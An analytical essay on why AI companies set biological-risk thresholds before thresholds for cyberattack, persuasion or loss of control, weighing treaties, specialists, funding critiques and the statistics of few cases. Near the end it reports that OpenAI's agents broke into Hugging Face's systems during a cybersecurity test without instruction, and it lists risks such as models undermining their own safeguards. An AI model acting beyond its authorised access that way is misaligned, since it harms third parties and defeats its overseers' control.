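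OpenAI has warned Astra's users that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the checks may interrupt work unrelated to security, and that a flagged task will stop if the customer is using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface. The new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead for OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

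OpenAI accepted these burdens once it had seen what Astra could do, so a company can act on a risk even when the safeguards are burdensome. Light safeguards don't guarantee that companies will adopt a threshold, either. OpenAI's High level for automated AI research requires only tighter security, which an ordinary customer would hardly notice, yet fewer companies have a threshold for that risk than for hacking.

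Biology may still have been an easier place to start because these filters take little away from most users, though biologists lose far more.

### Treaties, agencies and specialists

A treaty already banned biological weapons, so companies didn't have to argue about whether making one was a legitimate use of a chatbot. Persuasion is harder because most of it is lawful, and a company has to decide which kinds are harmful. But hacking into other people's computers is also widely illegal, and nuclear weapons also have treaties and inspectors. A ban may help explain why companies found biology easier than persuasion, but it doesn't explain why they acted on biological risk before the risk of cyberattacks.

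Governments also had agencies for dealing with disease. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) names public-health agencies, national laboratories, universities and biosecurity non-profits as partners, and promises vetted organisations access to more capable biological models. This shows that a company with a biological programme can find partners. But the plan dates from June 2026, long after OpenAI began tracking the risk, so it is poor evidence of why the company began tracking it.

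The condition of those agencies doesn't seem to have mattered much. Transformer reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the US health department's staff in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards that year. Neither company gave weaker public defences as its reason, though they may have made filters look more necessary.

Biology also had specialists with the time and money to write tests. Gryphon Scientific was working with AI developers by early 2023, and xAI could get test questions from SecureBio. Without such groups, each company would have had to find its own virologists.

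Other risks had specialists too. Computer security is a large industry, and METR studies how well AI systems can act on their own, which matters for loss of control. METR also introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Yet loss of control did not have firm thresholds from the start, so access to specialists was not enough. Biologists had an advantage because they could borrow questions and marking methods from an established science, while METR had to invent many of its own.

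### Money, open weights and what gets tested

Critics argue that biological risk was adopted so readily because it suited the people who funded and promoted it. *Propaganda or Science*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, examines every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models. It finds no good evidence for the policy paper's conclusion. The best citations were statements by Anthropic, based on data nobody outside the company could see, and the rest traced back to a single experiment without a control group.

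The funding charge appears in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One participant said the criticism implied that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had funded work in this area, was either supervising its grants badly or knowingly paying for propaganda. The participant wasn't sure this was right but thought it too serious to ignore.

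Some developers also stood to benefit commercially. A company that sells access to a closed model gains if governments restrict competitors who give their models away. Biology is a convenient argument for such restrictions because a company can filter a model it runs itself but not one that people have downloaded.

The critics were right that the 2023 evidence lacked a baseline, and several papers citing the same uncontrolled experiment count as only one piece of evidence.

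The charge of propaganda is weaker. Another participant in the forum discussion replied that RAND and Gryphon were already writing up a comparison with an internet-only group. When RAND published it, the comparison showed that the models had made no measurable difference, which counts against the charge. That doesn't show that the subject was well chosen, though, because a funder can pay for careful research and still skew the field by paying for far more of it on one risk than on another.

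The risk also appealed to companies without closed models. Meta, which had released the weights of Llama 2, adopted thresholds for both biology and cyberattack, and said it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. Its condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe leaves a lot of room for open releases, but Meta could have left biology out. The argument about open weights also has to be judged on its merits, whoever profits from it, and it is true that nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

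A more persuasive criticism is that attention goes to whatever companies can test. OpenAI formally requires a risk to be measurable before the company tracks it most closely. Testability can also shape priorities within biology. Eight of the nine sets of biological thresholds include one about people with limited skill or resources, yet most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers. Novices are much easier to recruit for a trial than experienced virologists.

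The same bias can draw attention away from defences that have nothing to do with chatbots. An AI company can test and filter its own model, but it can't rebuild a public-health system. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on resilience to disasters, told Transformer that measures unrelated to chatbots make up the "vast majority" of what people should do about biological risk.

OpenAI reasonably replies that its staff can't tell when to act on a threshold nobody can test. It keeps several hard-to-measure risks on a research list, including self-replication, models that undermine their own safeguards, and nuclear weapons, and names a possible response to each. For example, it would fully track self-replication if the evidence called for it.

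That is better than ignoring these risks, but harm can happen before a good test exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. The biological thresholds had led to filters and tighter security, but this pause followed an incident of unauthorised action by AI, for which OpenAI's thresholds were still exploratory.

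### Too few cases to find the cause

These comparisons cannot establish which feature of biological risk led companies to adopt it. There are only about six kinds of risk to compare (biology, cyberattack, automated AI research, nuclear weapons, persuasion and loss of control) and six possible explanations, or seven counting severity. With so few cases, an irrelevant feature can easily appear to be the cause.

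Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each risk has a given feature. The chance that the feature then matches the pattern of adoption in at least five of the six cases is

(6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ = 7 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.11.

Across six such features, the chance that at least one of them matches this well is

1 − (57 ÷ 64)⁶ ≈ 0.50.

So even if none of the six explanations were true, there would be about an even chance that at least one would fit the cases almost perfectly. The features also tend to occur together. A danger with a long history is more likely to have a treaty and specialists, and to be known to the public, so nobody can tell from these cases which feature led to its adoption.

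The companies influenced one another, so counting companies instead of risks doesn't help much. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its five criteria. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. The nine biological thresholds may therefore result from two or three independent decisions. If the first company had started with a different risk, the others might have chosen that risk too.

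Minutes and drafts from 2023 would be better evidence than any comparison, but companies haven't published them. The next best evidence is what companies do about new risks. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Loss of control still has no baseline, treaty or agreed test. If the new framework sets a firm threshold for it anyway, none of those three can be essential for adopting one. That would also suggest that a frightening incident can lead a company to adopt a threshold, as those three did for biology.
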